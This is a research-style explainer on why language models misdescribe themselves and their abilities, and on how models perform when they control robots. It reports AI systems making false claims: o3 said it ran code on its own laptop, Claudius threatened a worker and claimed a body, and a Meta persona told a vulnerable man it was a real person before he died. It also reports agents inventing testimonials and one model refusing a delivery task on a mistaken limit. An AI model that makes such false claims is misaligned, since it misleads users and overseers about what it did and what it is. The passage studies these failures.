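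Writing can also supply some of the missing knowledge of affordances. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write rules for which properties make each use possible, such as being metal and having a pointed part, and check them against databases of common knowledge. Adding these rules to the prompt raised the scores of some freely available models by up to 15.2 points. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier study that reproduced the human preference for towels over shirts and shirts over glasses by adding people's ratings of how things look and feel to simple word statistics.

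Movement can also be recorded as text. If a motion-capture system records the angles of 20 hand joints 100 times a second, a two-second lift produces 4,000 numbers, compared with six words in the sentence about the mug. A language model can learn from such files, but they are rare in ordinary writing, and joint angles don't include how hard the fingers pressed. The numbers also describe one hand lifting one mug, so someone with shorter fingers, or a robot with only two fingers, would need different ones.

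## Why do language models misjudge what they are and what they can do?

Language models learn mostly from the writing of people with bodies, and they sometimes describe themselves as if they had bodies too.

The best-known case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which the company had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions called it a "digital agent" and said that people at Andon Labs, a partner company, could do physical work such as restocking.

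On March 31, 2025, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons' cartoon home. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry goods, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

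The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at the research group Transluce found a similar problem when they tested OpenAI's o3 shortly before its release in April 2025. The model had no tool for running code, but it told users that it had run programs on its own MacBook Pro. It also blamed mistakes on how it had handled the laptop. Marks and colleagues describe one case in which it claimed to have miscopied a number by hand because the number had wrapped onto another line of the screen.

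The laptop came up in 71 of the hundreds of conversations that Chowdhury and colleagues generated by having people and AI agents question o3. They were looking for false claims, so although o3 produced this one repeatedly, the count doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would have seen it.

Milder versions are common. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why people crave sugar, it refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes a message in which Meta AI mentions a portable air conditioner it never used, and another in which Google's Gemini describes its experience of eating pizza.

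Some false claims come from a character that a company designed. The Reuters report *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had become easily confused after a stroke. He repeatedly asked "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta, whether it was real. It told him it was and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died three days later. Meta's rules for chatbots did not restrict them from claiming to be real people.

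### The persona selection model

A persona is a real or invented character whose words a language model can produce. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain why an assistant might describe itself as human.

In pretraining, a network learns to represent writers and characters. Most of these are human, although some are fictional robots or earlier chatbots. Post-training then rewards certain replies in conversations between a user and an assistant. Each rewarded reply is evidence about the assistant's character, and training makes characters who would give such replies more probable. Marks and colleagues call the resulting persona the Assistant. It may keep human traits that post-training did not remove.

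In its simplest form, the idea is a calculation with probabilities:

P(character | replies) ∝ P(character) × P(reply₁ | character) × P(reply₂ | character) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model assigns a 90 percent probability that a human expert is answering questions and a 10 percent probability that an AI system is. A clear explanation of photosynthesis is equally likely to come from either, so training on thousands of such explanations would not change those probabilities. A reply such as "I'm an AI, so I can't taste food" might be 1,000 times as likely to come from an AI system as from a human expert. Training on that one reply would raise the probability of an AI system to about 99 percent.

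A real network may not apply this lesson everywhere. It might learn to identify itself as an AI when someone asks what it is, but still write like a human shopkeeper when someone asks about a delivery. Claudius's instructions may have made this more likely. They described it as a digital agent, but they also included a name, a home office and a business that could go bankrupt, which people usually have.

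Odd results from other experiments fit the theory. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The training examples contained nothing about states, but a person who used those names would probably have lived at that time.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested a similar idea by changing the internal activity of three text-only models. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded its average activity for each one. They then subtracted the average across characters from the ordinary assistant's activity to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Adding activity along this direction makes a model more like its usual assistant, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

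When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name and its developer's. When they pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. When told it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama 3.3 70B invented human and nonhuman characters about equally often, and Gemma 2 27B rarely claimed to be human, so a model that stops acting as the Assistant doesn't always take on a human character.

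Lu and colleagues also pushed two base models along the direction toward the Assistant, which made them complete "My job is to" more often as a therapist or consultant would. This suggests that the Assistant inherits much of its character from helpful people in the pretraining text, and learns during post-training that it is an AI.

Some of the evidence for the persona selection model has other possible explanations. Almost anyone writing an article about sugar would use the phrase "our ancestors", so a network could produce it without representing the Assistant as human. Programmers often mention the computer on which they ran their code, which may be why o3 mentioned a MacBook. The theory is also hard to refute, because human-like behavior supports it and other behavior can be explained as a poor portrayal of the Assistant. For example, models make some mistakes that hardly any person would,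 such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip decided whether the model would get a task it preferred or a harmful one. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probabilities. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions even when the Assistant was not speaking.

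### Why reasoning models invented more tools

Human text alone can't explain how often models make false claims. Chowdhury and colleagues found that OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, were more likely than its GPT-series models to claim falsely that they had used a code tool. Both series learned from human writing, so the difference probably comes from later training or from how the models are used.

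One possible cause is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. Suppose a model scores one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for admitting that it can't do the task. If it has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting the problem earns none, so it should always guess. With a penalty of c points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if

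p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below one half. Without a penalty, training can teach it to answer confidently even when it has no way to find the answer.

Another possible cause is a difference between training and use. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the model can use Python while it reasons. With that tool, "I ran the code" would often be true. Chowdhury and colleagues tested o3 without it, and the model may have kept describing its work the same way.

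In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations on small open models. They wrote questions, such as what time it is in a named village, that a model could answer only with a particular tool, and withheld that tool. In another version, they supplied only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The table shows how often, in percent, each model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

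| Model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Trained further to use tools without reasoning first | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Trained further to reason, then use tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4 | 56.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-7B to reason before using tools had a much larger effect than training it to use tools directly. The rate also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, so the absence of a familiar tool can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that practice in producing long, confident chains of reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible inventions.

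Some of the difference between the models may come from how much each one learned rather than from reasoning, because the model that learned to reason first also became much better at the training tasks. The newer Qwen3-8B rarely invented a tool when none was available, even with reasoning switched on, so a model can reason without often inventing tools.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest a further cause, specific to how OpenAI runs its reasoning models. The software discards the model's reasoning from earlier turns before the model writes its next reply. If a user then asks how it found a number, the model has no record of what it did. A person might at least know they had forgotten, but the model has to produce a likely explanation from the conversation alone. It may say it ran some code, because that is a likely explanation for a programmer to give.

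### Agreement and long conversations

Post-training often rewards replies that users like, so a model may also make false claims because the user seems to want them. This could explain why the Meta chatbot claimed to be real, since Wongbandue kept asking for reassurance that it was. It could also explain some of o3's stories, because a question such as "How did you run the code?" assumes that the model ran it. It does not explain why Claudius kept insisting that it had a body when employees told it that it had none.

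Anthropic suggests that very long contexts may make models less predictable. Claudius had been working for weeks, and its instructions were only a small part of the text it handled. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes other agents that invented things during long tasks. In emails promoting their work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers, and a Claude Opus model insisted that many teachers were already using its product. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails. The two Claude agents invented facts about other people, not themselves, so they may have had a more general tendency to write what a promotional email usually contains.

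Lu and colleagues found that how close a model's reply is to the Assistant depends more on the user's latest message than on the conversation's history. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the content of that message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in how close the next reply was to the Assistant, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Models stayed close to the Assistant when users asked for code or editing, and moved away when users described emotional distress or pressed them to describe their own experiences, for instance by asking what the air tastes like.

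This is evidence that length isn't the only cause, though 15 turns is much shorter than a month of running a shop. Earlier messages also influence what a user writes next. An employee's question about an in-person delivery can keep a model in the role of a delivery driver, even if the model would answer the same question differently in a new conversation.

### Descriptions of older systems

Models also make the opposite mistake and deny abilities they have. A model with a web browser may tell a user that it can't look anything up, or one that accepts images may claim it can only read text. This is probably because developers collect the pretraining text before the model exists, so any description of AI assistants' abilities in that text is of earlier systems. Many articles from 2023 correctly explained that a particular chatbot could not browse the web, and a model trained on them may apply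 that description to its own persona.

There is good evidence that descriptions can affect a model in this way. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although none of its training examples had shown Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse. Marks and colleagues also report that internal features related to chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, are often active when a model talks with a user.

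None of these experiments measured how often a model denies an ability because of old training text. Post-training could produce the same error if developers teach a model to decline a kind of request and later give it a tool for fulfilling it. Marks and colleagues warn against one version of this, training a model to answer "I don't know" when it has the information but isn't allowed to share it, because the network may infer that the Assistant is a character who lies. They recommend training the model to say that it can't share the information.

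Language models can underestimate themselves, for example by overestimating how long they will take to do a task. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi asked models from four families to predict how long they would need for 68 tasks. Their predictions were four to seven times too long, and they often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. We would expect this error if the models relied on what people have written about how long such work takes people. When GPT-5 had to choose the quicker of two tasks, it was right for only 18 percent of the pairs in which the task that sounded harder was faster.

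A model can't learn its own speed from its training text, because the speed depends on the machine it runs on. Generating the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on a fast data center processor and 20 seconds on a home computer.

Newer agents may have learned to predict average task times better without learning to judge individual tasks. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* tested two newer agents on longer programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted an average of 99 minutes for tasks that took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes for tasks that took 17.5. Both gave similar predictions for short and long runs. On a scale where 0 means the same guess every time and 1 means predictions that rise exactly in line with the real times, Claude scored 0.24 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.19.

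### Can models predict their own success?

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broad early test of what models know about themselves and their relation to the rest of the world. Some of its questions are about actions that need a body, such as whether the model can scratch the user's head. Others require a model to predict its own behavior. A model can answer many of the questions about bodies from the fact that it is an AI, but predicting how well it will do on a particular task is harder.

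In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still predict somewhat better than chance which problems they would solve. When a problem they solved was randomly paired with one they failed, the solved problem had the higher estimate more than half the time. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models improved from one version to the next.

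The researchers then tested whether models could learn from their mistakes. In each of 512 trials, they offered a model nine paid programming jobs, one after another. The model could decline any job. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a failed one. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which jobs it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

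By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. Its failures made it more cautious, but no better at recognizing which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many jobs and earned almost nothing. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so their main problem was that the estimates were too high.

Working on a task did not always help models judge whether they would succeed, either. Barkan and colleagues had ten models try to fix software problems in up to 70 steps, and asked them after each step how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

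The newest models in these tests were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey from July 2026, reports that larger models are still overconfident, but mainly on difficult tasks, while smaller models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks.

Models do have some knowledge of themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) mentions studies in which models described habits they had acquired in training, predicted their own behavior on simple tasks better than other models could, and sometimes detected changes to their internal activity. But it is often hard to tell such knowledge from repetition of training text. The models tested in that paper consistently estimated the existential risk from AI at about 10 percent, although people disagree widely. The models may have some insight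 into what AI systems can do, or they may have been trained on the same published estimates.

### Pretraining gives no feedback on internal states

People know where their arms are through proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement. Receptors in the muscles detect how far each muscle has stretched, and people can check their arms' position by looking. Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that ordinary training gives a language model nothing comparable.

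His main example is the mixture-of-experts model, a network whose layers contain many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router in the layer chooses a few experts to process it. The router's choice affects the model's output, but no document in the training data records which expert the network used for the word "cat", so pretraining never rewards the model for predicting it. Pretraining also never rewards the model for predicting whether it will solve a problem, except where its abilities happen to match those of a person or system that somebody has described.

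The information is still inside the network, so a program can read it and use it as a training signal. Geiping trained models to answer questions about their own activity. Each training step changes the network's weights, which can also change the right answer, so he took the answer from the same computation he used to train the model rather than from a stored list. If the answers had been outdated, the model could have learned only to guess from the wording of the text.

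The table shows results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts in each of its expert layers. The look-up score comes from always giving the most common answer for that word and question in the training data. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Question about a token in the conversation | Chance | Look-up | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which expert did a given layer rank highest? | 3.1 | 19.0 | 62.8 |
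| Which expert did it rank third, or at another given place? | 3.1 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| What was the most likely next token, other than the real one? | under 0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 |
| At which layer did the final prediction settle? | 4.2 | 40.2 | 42.1 |

The model learned to report its top-ranked expert and its alternative predictions far more accurately than the look-up method could, but it learned almost nothing about when its prediction settled. Geiping also changed the router's choice by hand, which never happened in training. The model's reports were still better than chance in most cases, so they seem to depend at least partly on its internal activity. But when two experts were almost tied, the model could report the two candidates but not which one the router had chosen.

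The training also made the models claim human attributes less often when asked, for example, whether they owned a toothbrush. It did not make them more aware of their situation in general. On the parts of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Geiping used, the version trained on questions about experts scored 41.5 percent, compared with 42.4 percent before training. The training also did not reliably make the models' confidence a better guide to whether their answers to trivia questions were right.

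The model may also claim to be human less often because each training question describes it as a network with layers, tokens or a router. According to the persona selection model, learning to answer such questions should make the network more likely to answer as a machine, even if the answers didn't depend on its internal activity. Training another copy on the same questions with random answers would help separate the effect of the questions' wording from the effect of learning about that activity.

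### Tool lists, instructions and further training

Most agents now receive a list of the tools they can use. Pretraining could not have contained this information, and it can correct a model that wrongly believes it has or lacks a tool. But the model has to use the list properly. In Yin's experiments, Qwen3-8B made mistakes much more often when its list contained one irrelevant tool than when it had no tools. Telling models in the prompt not to invent tools helped only a little.

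Yin and colleagues also tried training the model on pairs of good and bad replies to make it more likely to report that it lacked a tool. This reduced the inventions but made the model less useful for other tasks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) still describes the trade-off as unsolved, though the experiments behind it used small models.

Instructions about identity are similarly useful but unreliable. In Lu's experiments, Qwen 3 usually still identified itself as a language model when the prompt told it to be an economist, whereas Claudius claimed to be human although its instructions called it a digital agent. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes how newer models and better tools made the shop more successful. Making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it promised anything was one of the most effective changes. The report mentions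 no further claims to be human, but Anthropic had changed several things at once and did not test for such claims separately.

Requiring a check has an advantage over asking a model to be honest, because the answer comes from outside the model. A program can record whether any code ran, and a clock can measure how long a task took. If the software puts these records in the conversation, a model can report what happened without remembering or inferring it. Barkan's job offers show the limits of this approach, because every model had access to its past successes and failures, but only some used them to make better decisions.

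Another method acts on the network's activity directly. Lu and colleagues measured how close a model's activity was to the Assistant at each token and corrected it if it fell below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies along that axis. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise the last term is zero and h stays the same. Applying this to several layers reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent when prompts assigned the model a dangerous character, without lowering its scores on tests of ability. The researchers did not measure whether it also stopped models from inventing birthplaces or laptops for themselves.

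Post-training can teach a model more directly what it is, by rewarding accurate answers about its identity and penalizing claims about actions it never took. Marks and colleagues suggest adding text to the training data that describes AI systems with traits people lack, such as having many copies or no lasting memory, so that the network has a suitable character to draw on. Such text can describe only what is true of a model wherever it runs, so the model still has to get information about its tools, its machine and the time available from its particular setting. For a model that controls a robot, the setting includes the size of the robot's body and its position, which can change with every movement.

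## What happens when a language model controls a robot?

In 2022 researchers at Google wanted a language model to plan tasks for a kitchen robot with wheels and one arm. If someone tells a language model that they have spilled a drink, it may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't use it.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe a system called SayCan, which divides the decision between two networks. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". A text-only language model, PaLM, gives each skill a probability of being a sensible next step. Another network receives the robot's camera image and estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at the skill from where it is now. It learned to do this by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for every success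 and 0 for every failure, so the average reward it expects is the probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product:

score = P(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | present situation)

The table is a worked example of the first step after a spill, when no sponge is in sight. The numbers are invented, except the feasibility scores of the last two skills.

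| Skill | Language score | Feasibility score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it used only the language model's score, but with both scores it goes to find one. Once the sponge is in front of it, the feasibility of picking it up might rise to 0.8, giving that skill the highest product. Ahn and colleagues always counted putting something down as feasible, because the language model already predicted that this comes after picking something up. They gave "done" a small fixed score so the robot would stop if nothing else was possible.

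In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84 percent of 101 instructions, compared with 67 percent when it used only the language score. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot or the room, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan chose correctly for 64 percent of these with the feasibility score and 18 percent without it.

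This improvement is little evidence about the limits of text as a source of knowledge. The feasibility score mainly supplied facts about the present situation, and a person who heard the instruction without seeing the kitchen or the robot might also suggest a vacuum cleaner. Carrying out the steps was a separate problem. The robot completed 74 percent of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60 percent in a real one. When Ahn and colleagues added drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

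### From motor commands to supervision

Many newer models accept images, so researchers can give them the robot's camera view and let them decide how it should move, which SayCan's language model never did. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, did this at Anthropic with 12 models from several companies. The robots included a simulated arm with seven joints, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12, and a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29. The tests also included toy problems, such as balancing a pendulum and keeping a pinball in the air with two flippers.

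The researchers varied how much of the work the language model had to do.

| Method | What the language model produces | What then moves the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A motor force or a hand movement at every step | The model's own numbers |
| Programming | A Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
| Training | A reward and other settings for reinforcement learning | The network that results |
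| Supervision | Directions for walking, or corrections to proposed arm movements | A network trained beforehand |

The average normalized score across all robots and tasks, excluding a separate set of navigation tests, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Within that average, scores differed greatly between methods.

When the models controlled the arm directly, they tried kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement they received a new image and readings from force sensors in the gripper. They succeeded in between 0 and 5.5 percent of attempts, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200. Newer models usually got further before they failed. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was much more likely than Claude Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it.

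Legged robots were harder because they fall over. Several models wrote programs that kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, and some could make it walk. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether it set the motors directly, wrote a program or trained a network. Models made some progress at keeping the humanoid balanced when it started upright.

The language models did much better when another network handled the movements. For the arm, that network was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On the 40 standard tasks, every language model did far better with MolmoAct than alone, but not as well as MolmoAct did by itself. Claude Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it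 overruled MolmoAct too often.

The researchers also set three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Some of the supervised systems occasionally completed them, and Claude Mythos Preview completed a significant share. General knowledge can therefore help a robot when its trained movements don't fit the task, but each model made only 36 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Seeing distances and keeping track of position

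A model may drop a plate because it hasn't learned how to hold one or because it got the plate's position wrong. To distinguish between these causes, Berman and colleagues gave the models a pointer, a small red X that the model could move across the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With the pointer, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent, and the other models also improved a great deal.

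The pointer contained no advice about grasping, so many of the earlier failures must have come from poor estimates of location and distance. Depth maps of the whole scene hardly helped, although they contained much the same information. The models could evidently use a distance given in answer to a question, but had trouble extracting it from a picture.

In another experiment, Gemini 3.1 described each scene, and the model controlling the arm received only the description instead of the image. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions. Trouble reading the images had held them back, and the descriptions partly made up for it. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests that they were using details in the images that the descriptions left out.

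A newer model also did worse with text than with sight. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a robot with two arms. The model succeeded 90 percent of the time at picking out objects when it used the cameras and chose the movements itself. It succeeded only 25 percent of the time on an easier test in which it had to select ready-made movements from text descriptions. The ready-made movements may have caused some of that difference.

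In Anthropic's navigation tests, models steered the Go2 robot by sending speed and turning commands to a trained walking network. The best score was 54 out of 100, again from Claude Mythos Preview. Writing the robot's heading in degrees next to each image improved every model's results. Most of the other visual aids made little difference, though a camera behind the robot helped the two strongest models.

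In one navigation test, the model had no camera. It received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all its commands before the robot moved. Most models failed at first but improved with practice runs, and Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. The models had apparently learned a sequence of commands for one hallway rather than a general way of turning maps into movements.

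Every model failed to take a real Go2 once around the corridors of an office. Some missed an opening and sent the robot past it. Others incorrectly inferred that the robot had turned into a corridor, then turned it again and sent it the wrong way. In a different test, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

However, a model can keep track of its surroundings over a few steps. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, had GPT-5.1 drive a small two-wheeled robot toward a toy penguin. After each camera image, the model could order the robot to go forward, reverse or turn. In one run, the penguin was on the left of the picture, and the robot drove so far forward that the penguin disappeared from view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin must be off to the left, and turned that way. Later in the run,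 it lost the penguin again and drove to a different one in the distance.

The robot reached and touched a penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth, it got stuck against a table leg and had no touch sensor to detect the contact. When the task was to knock the penguin over, GPT-5.1 succeeded twice, once found the penguin but didn't topple it, and twice didn't find it. After one collision, it reversed to check whether the penguin had fallen, saw that it hadn't, and hit it again.

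Spinelli and Martins see signs of a world model in a system that learned only from text and images. A world model in the strong sense does have to predict, among other things, where an object will be after a movement. But a simple rule, "turn toward the place where you last saw it", would produce the same behavior, and ten trials can't distinguish the two. OpenAI also hasn't published enough about GPT-5.1's training to rule out practice in simulated environments.

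A stronger model that wrote software instead of steering step by step still had difficulty with space. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divided finding and following a person with an indoor drone into five parts. On four of them, Claude Fable 5 in its best runs matched or beat reference programs written by people working with AI. It was much worse at the remaining part, turning videos of the office into a three-dimensional model. Because of the resulting errors, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew the real drone at it.

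These failures are only indirectly related to text. A model can learn from text what a corridor is, but it needs a camera or another sensor to measure the length of a particular one. Because a heading in degrees helped so much, the models must already have known something about how to use one. They lacked a reliable way to measure their position and update it as they moved.

### Too slow to stay upright

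Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay balanced. Even without reasoning first, the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. In tests of direct control on the legged robots, the researchers therefore paused the simulation while the model produced each command, so slow responses don't explain why the humanoid failed to stand up.

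GPT-6 Astra is also too slow to control a real robot, which would fall over while waiting for the model's first response. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated movement required 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, for a total wait of about two and three-quarter hours.

A model can avoid the delay by writing a program in advance, because the program runs at full speed. This fits Harry Collins's argument about the written rule for balancing a bicycle. A rule may work well in a fast controller even if a rider or a language model is too slow to use it.

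A robot arm bolted to a table can wait for its next command, and Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulation in the arm tests. But waiting becomes a problem when something else is moving. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model in a simulation that kept running while the model reasoned, and found that its observations could be out of date before the robot acted on them. This delay comes from limited computing speed, so more or better training text would not remove it.

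### Mistakes about the robot's body

Some robots don't need fast control from the language model. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used a wheeled robot with a tray to deliver butter in an office. The robot's own software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance, and the language model could tell it to drive, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photo or send a message. Three people also controlled the robot through a web page, without knowing the office or the tasks beforehand.

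The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent of the trials on average, and the people completed 95 percent. The table also gives the highest score any of the six models achieved on each task.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of any model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left | 0% | 0% | 100% |
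| Wait until someone takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Each model had only five attempts at each task, so one lucky run changes a score by 20 points. Sharrock and colleagues think luck explains the 60 percent score for route planning. Claude Opus 4.1 chose points in a straight line, ignoring walls, and after repeated failures the robot drifted around a corner to within reach of the kitchen.

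The two tasks with the lowest scores required attention to other people. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. Novels and etiquette guides contain many descriptions of people handing things over, so a lack of relevant text doesn't easily explain this behavior. The models probably could have explained why a waiter doesn't put down a plate and rush away, but they did not apply that knowledge to their own delivery.

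Sharrock and colleagues also found mistakes about what the robot's body could do. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms. Its instructions did say it had no arms, but they also said that people could put things on its tray. Llama seems to have assumed that fetching requires carrying things the way humans do, whereas language models that claim to own laptops or wear blazers describe themselves as if they had human bodies.

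In another case, a model sent the wheeled robot down stairs. After the researchers told it that the robot had wheels, it began avoiding stairs. So it had already learned that wheels and stairs don't go together, but it had lacked the fact that this robot had wheels. It still often failed to tell stairs from ramps. Once, even though it had been told about the wheels, it approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning, steered badly and drove off the edge.

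Developers can describe a robot's most important features in the prompt, but they can't list every action that its shape, weight and motors rule out. The model has to work out many of these limits itself. For example, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that without demonstrations, even GPT-6 Astra struggles to position a robot's body to use unfamiliar objects.

A language model controlling a robot can also pick up an unsuitable character from text. During early development of the test, a robot running Claude Sonnet 3.5 was low on battery and couldn't connect to its charger. The model produced pages of jokes about existential crises, a musical about docking, and a line from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Under the persona selection model, this would be a case of the language model playing a fictional malfunctioning robot instead of its usual assistant character.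 Newer Claude models didn't respond this way.

Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about robots, scored 27 percent, below Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests the extra training didn't help with these tasks. However, Google had not said which version of Gemini it started from, and a smaller starting model could explain the lower score.

### Precise movement and the models of late 2026

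OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within weeks people had used it to control robots that painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and sliced cucumbers. Earlier systems such as SayCan left the robot's movements to another network, but Astra could specify exactly where the gripper should move (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

The largest early test used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra camera images and the positions of the arms, and let it choose every target position. Ordinary software with no learned components converted these targets into joint movements. Astra completed 22.5 percent of the tasks on average, more than any of the 40 specialized robot networks on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9 percent with the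 same software.

Astra's lead came from some kinds of task and not others. DM0.5 was the best of the specialized networks.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long series of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

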